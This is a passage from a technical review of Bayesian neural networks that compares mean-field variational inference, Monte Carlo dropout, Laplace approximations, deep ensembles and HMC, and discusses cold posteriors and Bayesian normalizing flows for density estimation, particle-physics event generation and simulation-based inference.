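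$$\mathbb{E}_{q(\theta)}\big[\log p(\mathcal{D} \mid \theta)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(\theta)\,\|\,p(\theta)\big) \;\le\; \log p(\mathcal{D})$$

The expectation rewards weights that fit the data, and the KL term penalises departures from the prior. This is the VAE's lower bound with weights in place of latent vectors, and its gap from the log marginal likelihood is again a KL divergence, here from $q$ to the true posterior over weights. To obtain gradients, one writes each weight as $\mu_j + \sigma_j \varepsilon_j$, where $\varepsilon_j$ is standard Gaussian noise. The log-likelihood is a sum over examples, so it can be estimated from small batches. The method doubles the number of trainable parameters (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026, *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*).

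Mean-field inference discards correlations between weights and all but one of the posterior's modes. Suppose the posterior for two weights is Gaussian with unit variances and a correlation of −0.95, because the data determine their sum well and their difference poorly. The best mean-field fit gives each weight a variance of $1 - 0.95^2 = 0.0975$.

| Quantity | True variance | Mean-field variance |
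|---|---|---|
| Each weight | 1.00 | 0.0975 |
| Sum of the weights | 0.10 | 0.195 |
| Difference of the weights | 3.90 | 0.195 |

The approximation overstates the uncertainty in the sum by a factor of two and understates the uncertainty in the difference by a factor of twenty. Predictions for familiar inputs depend mostly on combinations of weights that the data have determined, like the sum, while predictions for unfamiliar inputs may depend on the difference. A mean-field network can therefore overestimate its uncertainty near the training data and underestimate it far away, which makes that uncertainty a poor warning of unfamiliar inputs. Thiagarajan and colleagues describe a similar pattern in practice, with variational uncertainties that tend to be larger than those from HMC and often fail to grow where data are sparse.

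In *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks*, Farquhar (2022) argues that independence restricts deep networks less than this example suggests. Multiplying two random matrices with independent entries gives a matrix with correlated entries, so successive layers can produce correlations that no single layer has. Under mild assumptions, three sufficiently wide layers can express any distribution over predictions, so a good mean-field solution exists, but training may not find it.

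Farquhar calls one difficulty in training a "soap bubble". With a million independent weights, each with a standard deviation of 0.01, nearly every sample lies about 10 units from the mean. This scatter makes the gradient estimates noisy. Farquhar proposes a modified distribution whose samples fall closer to the mean.

### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout switches off a random share of a network's units at each training step. Monte Carlo dropout also does this at prediction time, passing the same input through the network several times and averaging the outputs. Gillis and Trappenberg trace the method to a 2016 paper in which Gal and Ghahramani interpreted dropout as approximate Bayesian inference. In effect, $q$ is a distribution in which groups of weights take either their trained values or zero.

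Dropout adds almost no computation to training and requires storing only one set of weights. But all its members are thinned versions of the same network, so it misses modes that training from another random start would have found. The dropout rate, which the user usually fixes in advance, controls much of the disagreement among members. That disagreement therefore does not necessarily shrink as the dataset grows, whereas disagreement among samples from the true posterior would.

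### The Laplace approximation

The Laplace approximation starts from a network that has already been trained to its MAP estimate. It fits a Gaussian around those weights:

$$q(\theta) = N\big(\theta_{\text{MAP}},\, H^{-1}\big), \qquad H = -\nabla^2_\theta \log p(\theta \mid \mathcal{D})\big|_{\theta_{\text{MAP}}}$$

The matrix $H$ (not the energy in HMC) measures the curvature of the loss, and the variance is smaller in directions where the loss rises more steeply. The method ignores every other mode and any departure of the peak from a Gaussian shape.

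A full curvature matrix is impractical for large networks. A ResNet-18 image classifier has about 11.2 million weights, so its matrix would have $1.25 \times 10^{14}$ entries and take up about 500 terabytes. Practical versions of the method keep only the diagonal, approximate the matrix in blocks, or cover only the last layer. For ten classes, the last layer of a ResNet-18 has 5,130 weights, and its matrix fits in about 100 megabytes.

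Many implementations also replace the network with a linear approximation around the trained weights:

$$f_\theta(x) \approx f_{\theta_{\text{MAP}}}(x) + J(x)\,(\theta - \theta_{\text{MAP}})$$

where $J(x)$ holds the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. The output then has a Gaussian distribution centred on the trained network's own output, with covariance $J H^{-1} J^\top$, so no sampling is needed to find it.

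In a two-class problem where the sign of a single output decides the label, averaging over a symmetric distribution moves the probability towards 50% but never across it. The averaged classifier therefore gives every input, attacked or not, the same label as the original network. Linearised Laplace can make the classifier less confident when an attack succeeds, but in this setting it cannot raise robust accuracy against an ideal attacker. The same limit applies to a last-layer posterior, because the linear formula is exact there.

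A last-layer posterior also ignores uncertainty about the features that the earlier layers compute. If a foreign or manipulated image produces the same features as a training image, every member treats the two identically. Thiagarajan and colleagues instead fit a mean-field posterior to the whole network, calculate how much each weight contributes to predictive uncertainty, and run HMC only on the influential weights, with the others fixed at their means. They applied this to networks with tens to hundreds of thousands of weights.

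### Deep ensembles

A deep ensemble takes the unweighted average of the predictions of several networks, each trained separately from a different random start. The networks usually reach different modes, which a single Gaussian cannot represent. Gillis and Trappenberg consider deep ensembles the gold standard for uncertainty estimate quality.

Ensembles discard the width of each mode and the modes' relative probabilities. Each member lies near one mode, however broad that mode is, and how often training ends near a given mode depends on the optimiser as well as the posterior. Sommer and Rügamer therefore accept ensembles as valid posterior approximations only in special cases.

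Repulsive ensembles try to recover the missing width. Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin (2026), in *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks*, describe one version that trains all members together with the update

$$\theta_i \leftarrow \theta_i + \eta\big[\nabla \log p(\theta_i \mid \mathcal{D}) - \nabla \log \rho(\theta_i)\big]$$

where $\rho$ is an estimate of how densely the members crowd around $\theta_i$. The posterior gradient pulls members towards probable weights, and the other term pushes them apart. Because of the symmetries, two members can be far apart in weight space and still compute the same function. Some versions therefore push apart the members' predictions instead of their weights.

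### How close the approximations come

Judging these shortcuts requires something close to the true posterior. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) ran full-dataset Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on modern architectures, which provided the reference measurement of the time. They spread the computation over 512 TPUs, Google's machine-learning chips, and used up to 100,000 leapfrog steps per iteration.

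The step size had to be tiny for most proposals to be accepted. The average acceptance probability was 72% with steps of $10^{-5}$, but only 12.5% with steps of $5 \times 10^{-4}$. For the main CIFAR-10 run, the prior's width determined the trajectory length, which came to 70,248 leapfrog steps per sample. Three chains each ran for 290 iterations, and discarding the first 50 from each left 720 samples. The total computation was equivalent to more than 60 million passes through the training data.

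A standard test of convergence, $\hat{R}$, compares the variation across all chains combined to the variation within each one. A value near 1 means that a single chain varies about as much as all of them combined. $\hat{R}$ was below 1.1 for about 91% of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10 and for 98% on IMDB, a dataset of film reviews. It was also below 1.1 for most individual weights, but it was very large for some, so the chains had not explored the same regions of weight space. Symmetry could explain part of this, since chains in two reordered copies of a mode would have different individual weights but produce the same predictions.

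A single HMC chain also passed through three peaks that looked isolated in a two-dimensional slice of weight space. HMC is very unlikely to jump between truly isolated modes, so Izmailov and colleagues concluded that regions whose networks make quite different predictions must be connected. A Gaussian centered on one trained network would miss most of such a connected region.

The study then compared methods that need less computation with HMC on the CIFAR-10 test images. Total variation in the table is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of class probabilities, averaged over images.

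| Method | Accuracy (%) | Same top class as HMC (%) | Total variation from HMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 89.64 | 94.01 | 0.074 |
| Stochastic-gradient HMC, cyclical steps | 89.63 | 92.67 | 0.099 |
| SGLD | 89.32 | 91.54 | 0.110 |
| Deep ensemble of 50 | 88.49 | 91.52 | 0.115 |
| Mean-field variational inference | 86.45 | 88.75 | 0.136 |
| Single trained network | 83.44 | 85.48 | 0.190 |

The agreement figures for HMC measure how well one chain matches the other two, so 94% is roughly the highest score any method could be expected to reach. Deep ensembles, which many researchers regard as non-Bayesian, came closer to HMC than mean-field variational inference did, and about as close as SGLD.

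The accuracy column supports the claim that averaging improves generalisation. HMC beat the single network by six percentage points, although it lost that advantage on corrupted images. None of the methods used data augmentation, the usual practice of training on randomly shifted and mirrored copies of each image, so the single network was a weaker baseline than most practitioners would use.

Izmailov and colleagues also warn against judging Bayesian networks in general by the performance of variational inference or stochastic-gradient sampling. A mean-field network may fail a test because of its approximation to the posterior, and the exact posterior might still fail a test that an ensemble passes.

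### Cold posteriors

In 2020, Wenzel and colleagues reported that Bayesian networks often predicted better when they made the posterior artificially narrow. They raised it to a power set by a temperature $T$:

$$p_T(\theta \mid \mathcal{D}) \propto \big[p(\mathcal{D} \mid \theta)\,p(\theta)\big]^{1/T}$$

Bayes' rule corresponds to $T = 1$. For a Gaussian posterior, the variance is proportional to $T$, and as $T$ approaches zero the posterior concentrates on the MAP estimate. In their experiments, the posterior at $T = 1$ did worse than a single conventionally trained network, while "cold" posteriors with $T < 1$ did better. This was a serious objection to the whole approach, because more accurate inference won't help if the correct posterior predicts badly.

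Izmailov and colleagues reached a different result with the same kinds of network. At $T = 1$, HMC beat both the single network and the deep ensemble on CIFAR-10 and IMDB, and on IMDB no other temperature they tried gave better accuracy or likelihood. When they reran the earlier code without data augmentation, the effect disappeared. They attribute the effect to augmentation, which exposes the network to more data than the likelihood accounts for and so leaves the posterior at $T = 1$ too wide.

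Augmentation probably does not fully explain the effect. Cheng and colleagues cite work by Nabarro and co-authors in which it persisted even when the likelihood treated augmented images in a principled way. Another explanation is that the makers of benchmark datasets filter and clean their images, so the labels are more reliable than the standard classification likelihood assumes, and a colder posterior compensates by giving the labels more weight. Sommer and Rügamer attribute much of the effect to augmentation and the choice of likelihood, and do not regard it as evidence that the posterior is the wrong target.

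The inference method can also produce the effect. Cheng and colleagues tested seven approximate methods on three image datasets without data augmentation, at temperatures from 1 down to $10^{-7}$. Mean-field methods improved markedly at lower temperatures, the Laplace approximation gave mixed results, and repulsive ensembles changed much less. Switching between four simple families of prior made little difference. The mean-field methods were the least accurate, even at their best temperatures.

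The two-weight example suggests why cooling helps mean-field inference and how it could do harm. A temperature of about 0.51 lowers the variance of the sum from 0.195 to its correct value of 0.10. It also lowers the variance of the difference to 0.10, although the true value is 3.90. Cooling could therefore improve scores on familiar test data while making the network even more overconfident on unfamiliar inputs. Researchers who tune the temperature on ordinary validation data would not notice this added overconfidence.

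### The 2026 case for sampling

Sommer and Rügamer argue that once a chain has a good starting point, usually a conventionally trained network, sampling now takes roughly as long as the training did. Older methods took 10 or 100 times as long. In their example, which used a small regression network with three hidden layers of 16 neurons, an ensemble needed 35 members to match a single chain of 1,000 samples and took longer to run.

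They also collect results for larger networks. The baselines are deep ensembles and stochastic weight averaging, which averages the weights from several points in a training run into one network.

| Network and data | Weights sampled | Baseline | Log loss, baseline | Log loss, sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 11.2 million | Deep ensemble | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| Vision transformer, Imagenette | 22 million | Deep ensemble | 0.99 | 0.77 |
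| Wide convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | 73 million | Weight averaging | 0.56 | 0.31 |

The largest experiment in the collection sampled 218 million of the 8 billion parameters of Llama 3, a language model, with mixed results. The figures are good evidence that sampling is feasible at this scale, but weaker evidence that it is generally better, because Sommer and Rügamer chose them as examples and took the ResNet and transformer results from a study that Sommer led. Accuracy hardly changed in those two experiments, rising from 90% to 91% in one and staying at 77% in the other. None of the comparisons measured resistance to attacks.

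Sommer and Rügamer estimate that predicting with the sampled networks can also take up to 1,000 times as much computation as predicting with a single network, because every sampled network has to process every input. Storing a thousand copies of the 73-million-weight network would take about 290 gigabytes. Sommer and Rügamer recommend saving the samples to disk and later compressing them into a smaller set that gives similar predictions, but they consider how to compress them well an open research problem.

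They also concede that nobody can guarantee that the chains will converge in a network of realistic size. They add that standard diagnostics are of limited help, because those based on weights are uninformative when many weight settings give the same function, and those based on predictions can give good scores to chains that are misleadingly alike.

Baglioni, Keup and colleagues (2026), in *Kernel Renormalization in Bayesian Deep Neural Networks*, show that a sampling chain can appear to have reached equilibrium when it hasn't. They sampled fully connected networks trained to tell cars from planes in CIFAR-10 images. In networks with six or more hidden layers, the training loss fluctuated around a steady value, then dropped abruptly to a lower level and stayed there. The test error fell too. With some samplers, the false plateau could last for millions of updates. Four samplers that explore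 in different ways gave consistent results, and the drop became more pronounced as the researchers enlarged the network and the dataset together.

A researcher who stopped the run on the plateau would have had good reason to think it had converged. $\hat{R}$ could also have been close to 1 if all the chains were still there. Baglioni and colleagues observed this in small networks, with only 500 training images in one example, and at a low temperature of 0.01. Whether it happens in large convolutional networks or transformers is unknown. Starting from trained networks, as Sommer and Rügamer recommend, might avoid the plateau because the chains begin at a low loss. But the chains may then stay close to their starting points, and pooling them equally leaves the relative probabilities of the modes as uncertain as in a deep ensemble.

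### Extra obstacles for generative models

Nearly all of this evidence comes from classifiers and regression networks. Normalizing flows and language models that predict one token at a time have exact likelihoods, so the same algorithms apply to them directly. For VAEs, the lower bound has to replace the likelihood. Diffusion and flow-matching models generally need a Gibbs posterior because, as Gegenfurtner and colleagues note, a diffusion loss can be interpreted as a likelihood only if it is suitably weighted across noise levels.

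The Gibbs posterior has the form

$$p_\lambda(\theta \mid \mathcal{D}) \propto p(\theta)\, e^{-\lambda L(\theta, \mathcal{D})}$$

where $L$ is the training loss and $\lambda$ sets its scale. With a uniform prior, $\lambda$ works exactly like $1/T$, and making it four times larger halves the spread of the weights in a Laplace approximation. In a classifier, $T = 1$ has a special status because Bayes' rule singles it out. Here no value of $\lambda$ does, so the user has to choose how uncertain the model should be. If $L$ is an average over examples, as is usual, the posterior doesn't even narrow as the dataset grows unless $\lambda$ grows with it.

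The loss can also only be estimated, even with a pass through the whole dataset, because it averages over noise levels and noise vectors that have to be sampled. Suppose the loss is scaled like a log-likelihood and the random draws independently shift each example's contribution by about 0.1 nats. Over 50,000 examples, the total is then off by about 22 nats. HMC's acceptance test depends on energy differences of around 1, so an error this large would make it unreliable. Reusing the same noise draws throughout would make the test consistent, but the chain would then sample a posterior for those particular draws.

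The computation required has so far kept the posteriors small. For their CIFAR-10 diffusion model, Gegenfurtner and colleagues treated only the first layer as uncertain and presented the result as a proof of concept. All ensemble members share the remaining layers, so they also share anything those layers have stored about the training images. The experiment cannot show what a posterior over the whole network would do.

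Each additional member also adds more computation than it would in a classifier. A classifier with ten members needs ten network evaluations per image. If a diffusion model takes 100 steps to follow the path between an image and noise, comparing the densities that ten members assign to one image takes 1,000 evaluations, plus estimating the trace at each step. Generating an image requires evaluating only one member, though all ten must be stored. Averaging the members' scores at every denoising step takes ten times as many evaluations.

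## Bayesian normalizing flows and overfitting

Normalizing flows are the easiest generative models to treat in a Bayesian way because their likelihoods can be computed exactly. They also tend to overfit, so Bayesian averaging could help them a lot when data are scarce. Researchers have wanted Bayesian flows to give better density estimates for new data and reliable error bars on those estimates, but so far the evidence is stronger for the error bars.

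### A prior on the shape of a distribution

Trippe and Turner built their Bayesian flow to predict the whole distribution of an outcome $y$ from features $x$, for example the distribution of house prices given facts about the neighbourhood. A neural network takes $x$ as input and outputs the parameters of a one-dimensional flow, which gives the density of $y$. Overfitting is a particular danger here because the same features rarely occur twice, so the network usually has to infer the distribution for each $x$ from at most one outcome.

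The flow is a chain of radial steps, each of which stretches or squeezes the number line around a single point:

$$f(z) = z + \frac{\alpha\beta(z-\gamma)}{\alpha + |z-\gamma|}, \qquad f'(z) = 1 + \frac{\alpha^2\beta}{(\alpha+|z-\gamma|)^2}$$

Here $\gamma$ is the centre of the distortion, $\alpha$ sets how far it reaches and $\beta$ sets its strength. The steps transform data into noise, so the density of $y$ is the Gaussian density at the transformed point multiplied by the slope of each step. With $\alpha=\beta=1$ and $\gamma=0$, the slope of a single step is 2 at the centre and 1.06 three units away, and the density at the centre doubles from 0.40 to 0.80. A negative $\beta$ lowers the density there instead. Earlier radial flows transformed noise into data, so computing the density of an observed point required finding the inverse numerically.

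It is not obvious what a prior over raw network weights implies about the distributions the network will produce. Trippe and Turner made their prior easier to interpret by writing $\beta = e^{\hat\beta}-1$ and letting the network output $\hat\beta$. The logarithm of the slope at the centre is then exactly $\hat\beta$, so the prior on the weights that feed into $\hat\beta$ controls how much each step is likely to change the log-density. If $\hat\beta$ has a prior width of 0.1, a typical step changes the density by about 10% at most. A width of 1 allows a factor of 2.7, and as the width shrinks to zero the model becomes an ordinary Gaussian.

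Another setting, $\lambda$, scales the weights between the hidden layer and the outputs. A small $\lambda$ keeps the shape of the distribution nearly the same for every $x$, and a large one lets it vary. The user can therefore decide in advance whether to use the model's flexibility for a complicated shape or for one that changes with the input. Trippe and Turner admit that closeness in parameter space is an unsatisfying measure of how similar two distributions are. For instance, it is hard to encode in such a prior the fact that taxis do not pick up passengers in a river.

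Trippe and Turner approximated the posterior with a mean-field Gaussian but fixed the variances of the weights instead of learning them, because this usually worked better. This makes the method less Bayesian than it looks, because the KL term in the training objective then depends only on the means of the weights. For a Gaussian prior centred on zero, it reduces to weight decay plus a constant. The method therefore amounts to training with weight decay and random noise on the weights, then averaging over 20 sampled networks. They chose the noise level for the weights entering the hidden layer by its performance on validation data, much as one would choose a dropout rate.

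### Results on six small datasets

The main test used six regression datasets from the public UCI repository, each split into training and test data in 20 different ways. The networks had one hidden layer of 50 units. The table gives the mean log-likelihood of the test points in nats, where higher is better. The two Gaussian networks predict a different mean for each $x$ but assume the same noise variance everywhere. Trippe and Turner took the HMC results from an earlier paper that used the same splits.

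| Dataset | Observations | Five-step flow, mean-field | Gaussian network, mean-field | Gaussian network, HMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yacht | 308 | −0.21 | −1.00 | −1.62 |
| Boston housing | 506 | −2.37 | −2.62 | −2.27 |
| Energy | 768 | −0.67 | −0.57 | −0.93 |
| Concrete | 1,030 | −2.97 | −3.00 | −2.72 |
| Wine | 1,588 | −0.76 | −0.97 | −0.91 |
| Power | 9,568 | −2.68 | −2.79 | −2.70 |

Trippe and Turner judged the five-step flow the best model overall. On Boston housing it gained 0.25 nats over the mean-field Gaussian network, which made a typical test price about 28% more probable. It gained 0.79 nats on the yacht data, where it had learned non-Gaussian noise that changed with the input.

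These comparisons don't measure what averaging contributes. Both the flow and the mean-field Gaussian network average over weights, so the difference between them comes mainly from the flow's more flexible density. The other flexible models in the study, mixture density networks and networks with random inputs, were also Bayesian. The paper's supplement includes flows trained without a prior or regularisation, but only on an artificial dataset of 5,000 points and with no Bayesian version for comparison. Among these, a two-step flow scored 2.12 nats on held-out data and a five-step flow 2.08, so the extra flexibility didn't help.

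The Bayesian treatment did not always prevent overfitting either. When Trippe and Turner gave their Bayesian mixture density network 20 components instead of two, its score on Boston housing fell from −2.65 to −2.74. They suspected overfitting on the two smallest datasets and blamed a prior that used one width for all the weights. On the wine data, a mixture with five components scored +1.43, far above every flow. The wine labels are whole-number ratings, and the mixture had placed a very narrow Gaussian on one of them. Density can grow without limit on a value that repeats exactly, so that score is an artefact of treating the ratings as continuous.

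Trippe and Turner suspected that inaccurate inference was limiting the flows' performance. The Gaussian networks give a rough idea of how much this might matter, because they differ mainly in how they approximate the posterior. On the Boston housing data, HMC gained 0.35 nats over mean-field inference, which is more than the flow gained from its flexible shape. On the concrete data, HMC gained 0.28 nats and the flow gained 0.03. HMC did worse than mean-field inference on the energy and yacht data, where Trippe and Turner thought the sampler had probably not converged. They did not try HMC on a flow, so their suspicion remained untested.

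Their large taxi model hardly tests the Bayesian idea. They fixed the posterior uncertainty of its weights at $10^{-5}$, against a prior width of 1, so any two sampled networks were practically identical, and the resulting maps of Manhattan are in effect the output of a single network. Averaging would probably have helped little anyway, because the model was trained on more than a million trips.

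### The same flow with simpler remedies

In *Noise Regularization for Conditional Density Estimation*, Rothfuss, Ferreira and colleagues (2019) came closer to a direct comparison. They trained a flow of the same general type with several remedies for overfitting and chose the strength of each by cross-validation. The table shows mean test log-likelihoods over three data splits, with five random starts per split. It omits the L1 penalty, which performed much like the L2 penalty.

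| Dataset | Training examples | Noise on the data | Weight decay | L2 penalty | Variational Bayes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston housing | 405 | −2.48 | −3.12 | −14.2 | −5.99 |
| Energy | 615 | −1.21 | −1.22 | −1.34 | −1.11 |
| Concrete | 824 | −3.03 | −3.12 | −3.99 | −3.55 |
| Euro Stoxx returns | 2,536 | 3.90 | 3.82 | 3.50 | 3.34 |
| New York taxis | 8,000 | 5.20 | 5.19 | 5.13 | 5.10 |

The comparison with the L2 penalty comes closest to isolating the effect of averaging, because training with that penalty gives the MAP estimate under a Gaussian prior. Variational Bayes beat the L2 penalty on the three smallest datasets and lost to it on the two largest. This pattern would be expected if averaging matters most when the data leave the weights uncertain, but the evidence is noisy. On Boston housing, the standard deviations were 2.45 for variational Bayes and 9.6 for the L2 penalty.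 The pattern also depended on the model. Of two models that add up simple densities, variational Bayes beat the L2 penalty on all five datasets for the mixture density network and lost on all five for the kernel mixture network.

A change of optimiser settings mattered more than Bayesian averaging. The weight decay and L2 columns differ only in how the training algorithm applies shrinkage. Adam, the optimiser in these experiments, rescales gradients separately for each weight. This rescaling affects the L2 penalty but not weight decay, which shrinks the weights directly. On Boston housing, replacing the L2 penalty with weight decay gained 11 nats, while replacing it with variational Bayes gained 8.

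A few points can pull the average log-density down to −14. The Boston test set holds 101 houses, and a single house with a log-density of −1,000 would lower the mean by about 10 nats. On small datasets, any method that keeps the density from collapsing between the training points therefore scores better, whether or not it represents uncertainty about the weights.

Adding noise to the data does this in a direct way. At each training step, Rothfuss and colleagues shifted the features and outcomes by small random amounts with standard deviation $h$. For small shifts, the expected loss at a training point $v$, which stands for the features and outcome together, is approximately

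$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(v+\xi)\big] \approx \ell(v) + \frac{h^2}{2}\,\mathrm{tr}\,\nabla^2 \ell(v)$$

where $\ell$ is the negative log-density and $\xi$ is the noise. The extra term penalises sharp peaks at the training points. Suppose the model puts a Gaussian spike of width $s$ on a single outcome. Without noise, the loss is $\ln s$ plus a constant, and it falls forever as the spike narrows. With noise it becomes $\ln s + h^2/2s^2$, which is lowest at $s = h$, so narrowing the spike any further no longer pays. A prior on the weights can discourage spikes too, but only indirectly, because the weights affect the density through the parameters of the flow. Rothfuss and colleagues think this is why penalties on the weights gave such variable results.

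Adding noise to the data beat variational Bayes on four of the five datasets. On the fifth, energy, variational Bayes led by 0.10 nats with a standard deviation of 0.22. When Rothfuss and colleagues tuned more of the settings, their flow with noise scored −2.40 on Boston housing, −2.93 on concrete and −1.23 on energy, compared with −2.37, −2.97 and −0.67 for Trippe and Turner's five-step Bayesian flow. Small gaps are weak evidence because the splits and architectures differed, but a single network trained with noisy data apparently matched the Bayesian flow on two of the three datasets.

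The scores of the two Bayesian flows differ far more from each other. On Boston housing, one scored −2.37 and the other −5.99, although both used Gaussian approximations to the posterior. Trippe and Turner's interpretable prior and fixed variances may explain much of the gap. Either way, one Bayesian flow's score is little help in predicting another's.

One drawback of noise is that the user has to reduce it as the dataset grows, whereas an exact posterior narrows by itself. In simulated tests, a constant amount of noise helped when there was little data but kept the model from improving as the dataset grew. Rothfuss and colleagues prove that the fit converges to the right answer if $h$ shrinks towards zero, but not too quickly. Noise also blurs any detail finer than $h$. Because of the same trade-off, modern image flows give exact densities only for noisy images.

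### Heavier tails and early stopping

Flows with a Gaussian base distribution are also sensitive to outliers. Such a flow maps each data point to a noise vector $u$, and its loss grows with the squared length of that vector. Alexanderson and Henter (2020), in *Robust model training and generalisation with Studentising flows*, replaced the Gaussian with Student's $t$ distribution, whose loss grows only logarithmically:

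$$\ell_{\text{Gauss}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\|u\|^2 + \text{const}, \qquad \ell_{t} = \tfrac{\nu + D}{2}\,\ln\!\Big(1 + \frac{\|u\|^2}{\nu}\Big) + \text{const}$$

$D$ is the number of dimensions, and a smaller $\nu$ gives heavier tails. In 63 dimensions, a typical squared length is about 63. A point with ten times that squared length has a loss 284 nats above typical under the Gaussian, but only 101 nats under a $t$ distribution with $\nu = 50$. Outliers therefore affect the weights less during training under the $t$ distribution, and worsen the test score less.

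Bayesian averaging over the unknown mean and variance of a Gaussian gives a Student's $t$ distribution with $n-1$ degrees of freedom, which has heavier tails than the Gaussian. These tails grow lighter as data accumulate. Alexanderson and Henter also use a Student's $t$, but they set its degrees of freedom, $\nu$, by hand. Their method needs only one network and about 20 lines of code.

When photographs made up 1% of the test images, the mean loss of flows trained on clean handwritten digits rose from 1.16 to 1.63 with a Gaussian base, but only from 1.13 to 1.26 with a $t$ distribution ($\nu = 50$). On average, a photograph's loss was therefore about 47 units higher than a digit's under the Gaussian and about 13 units higher under the $t$ distribution. The smaller gap makes the likelihood more stable, but it may also make the flow worse at flagging foreign images.

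Replacing the Gaussian base with a $t$ distribution reduced overfitting most clearly on motion-capture data, where flows generated walking or gesturing figures. With the Gaussian base, the validation loss began to rise steeply early in training and kept rising. With the $t$ distribution, it soon levelled off, and the training loss was essentially the same as with the Gaussian. The gap between the two losses therefore shrank because predictions on the validation data improved. In the Gaussian example of Bayesian averaging, by contrast, most of the reduction in the gap came from a worse fit to the training points.

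Early stopping would also have limited the damage on the motion data, without extra computation, by ending training when the validation loss started to rise. But Alexanderson and Henter found that the generated motions generally kept improving after that point. Held-out likelihood drops sharply when a model gives unusual movements very low probability, while viewers mostly notice unnatural movements. Stopping at the best likelihood may therefore suit density estimation but be too early for generating samples. Alexanderson and Henter did not test a Bayesian flow, so it is unclear whether averaging would add any benefit beyond that of heavier tails.

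### Error bars for simulated particle collisions

Particle physicists use flows to imitate slow simulations of collisions at the Large Hadron Collider. A trained flow can generate far more events than it learned from, so the random scatter in the generated sample can become negligible. But generating more events does not remove the errors the flow picked up from its finite training set. *Understanding Event-Generation Networks via Uncertainties* (Bellagente, Haußmann and colleagues, 2021) uses a posterior over the weights to estimate those errors.

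The Bayesian invertible network is a flow made of coupling layers. Each layer splits its input into two halves, then rescales and shifts each half by amounts that small networks compute from the other half. The small networks' weights have a mean-field Gaussian posterior, and training maximises the usual variational objective using the flow's exact log-likelihood. Because training also fits the variances, the posterior can narrow as the dataset grows, which was not possible with Trippe and Turner's fixed variances.

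The error bar on the averaged density at a point $x$ is $\sigma(x)$, the standard deviation of the sampled networks' densities at $x$. Computing $\sigma$ everywhere gives an uncertainty map. For physical quantities that require summing over other variables, such as the energy of one particle, Bellagente and colleagues generated a histogram from each of 30 to 50 sampled networks and measured the spread in each bin.

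They first trained the network on 300,000 points from simple two-dimensional distributions. One had a density of $2x$ between 0 and 1 and was flat in the other direction. If the error bar reflected only the number of nearby training points, it should have grown steadily with $x$. Instead, it had a minimum near the middle, at about $x = 0.45$. Bellagente and colleagues explain this by comparing the network to someone fitting a straight line. The total probability must be 1, so a line with slope $a$ has the form $p(x) = 1 + a(x - \tfrac{1}{2})$, and an error $\Delta a$ in the slope gives

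$$\sigma(x) \approx \big|x - \tfrac{1}{2}\big|\,\Delta a$$

All plausible lines cross in the middle. With a slope of 2 that is uncertain by 4%, the formula gives an error of 0.032 at both $x = 0.1$ and $x = 0.9$, although the density is nine times higher at $x = 0.9$. The observed map had roughly this shape, though it wasn't perfectly symmetric and never reached zero. A small error bar can therefore mean either that there are many training examples nearby or that the plausible functions happen to agree there.

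The error bars shrank as training data increased. For the density $3x^2$, the error bar at $x = 0.5$, where the density is 0.75, was between 0.11 and 0.15 with 10,000 training points, about 0.06 with 100,000 and 0.03 with a million. Bellagente and colleagues kept the number of weight updates the same, so longer training does not explain the change. A hundredfold increase in data reduced the uncertainty by a factor of about four, whereas an error that falls with the square root of the sample size would have shrunk tenfold. These readings are rough, with an uncertainty of 0.03 on the middle value, but they suggest that the mean-field posterior narrows more slowly than the square-root rule would predict.

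The physics test used about a million simulated collisions in which two protons produce a Z boson that decays into an electron and a positron. The error bars covered the difference between the predicted and true distributions for nearly every quantity. The exception was the combined mass of the electron and positron, which has a narrow peak at the mass of the Z boson. Flows tend to make that peak too wide and too low. A posterior over weights can reveal an error only if some plausible weight settings avoid it, and here they all seem to have produced the same error. The error bars were also unreliable at high electron energies, where training events were rare. They grew at first as the fit worsened, but then became too small to account for the error.

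Where the density was stable and featureless, the spread across an ensemble of separately trained flows matched the Bayesian error bar. Simple ensembles of similar size had more difficulty recovering detailed patterns, such as the dip in the middle of the straight-line example. Bellagente and colleagues attribute this partly to the Bayesian network's built-in regularisation. They describe the comparison only in words, so it doesn't establish how many ensemble members would have been enough.

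An error bar is calibrated if the truth falls inside it as often as its stated level implies, and one that shrinks with more data can still be too small or too large. *Calibrating Bayesian Generative Machine Learning for Bayesiamplification* (2024) presents a way to measure calibration and applies it to a continuous normalizing flow on a low-dimensional toy problem. The study compares a mean-field posterior with Monte Carlo sampling of the weights and focuses on sharp edges in the distribution, where flows struggle. It then uses calibrated error bars to estimate how many true events would carry as much information as the generated sample. For smooth features, this number was larger than the training set. The flow can add information because it assumes that the density is smooth, which is wrong at a sharp edge.

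### Inference from very few simulations

In simulation-based inference, a scientist has a simulator that turns parameters into observations and wants to infer the parameters from an observation. For example, an epidemic model turns an infection rate and a recovery rate into a map of cases, and the scientist wants to know which rates could have produced a given map. One approach is to run the simulator many times and train a flow to output a distribution over the parameters $\varphi$ for any observation $x$. Specialists also call this distribution a posterior, but it is over the simulator's parameters, not the network's weights.

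If each simulation takes hours, the flow may have only a few dozen examples to learn from. It then tends to return a narrow distribution around the wrong parameter values. The standard check is expected coverage, which measures how often the true parameters fall inside the flow's 95% region over many simulated cases. The flow is overconfident if coverage is below 95% and conservative if it is above. Overconfidence is usually worse in science because researchers may reject a correct theory.

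Delaunoy, de la Brassinne Bonardeaux and colleagues (2024), in *Low-Budget Simulation-Based Inference with Bayesian Neural Networks*, averaged the flow over a posterior on its weights. They argue that the usual Gaussian prior on weights is unsuitable here. Before training, a network with weights drawn from that prior produces more or less arbitrary distributions over $\varphi$. Their average is generally not calibrated, and a handful of simulations can't be expected to correct this.

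They therefore chose a prior over the weights that makes the average over untrained networks equal the scientist's own prior $p(\varphi)$. That average ignores the observation but is calibrated by definition, since parameters drawn from $p(\varphi)$ fall in its 95% region 95% of the time. To allow for learning, they modeled the network's output as a Gaussian process, a random function that varies around the mean $p(\varphi)$. They then adjusted the means and widths of a Gaussian distribution over the weights until networks drawn from it behaved like draws from that process. This step needs only the plausible ranges of the parameters and observations, so it uses no simulations.

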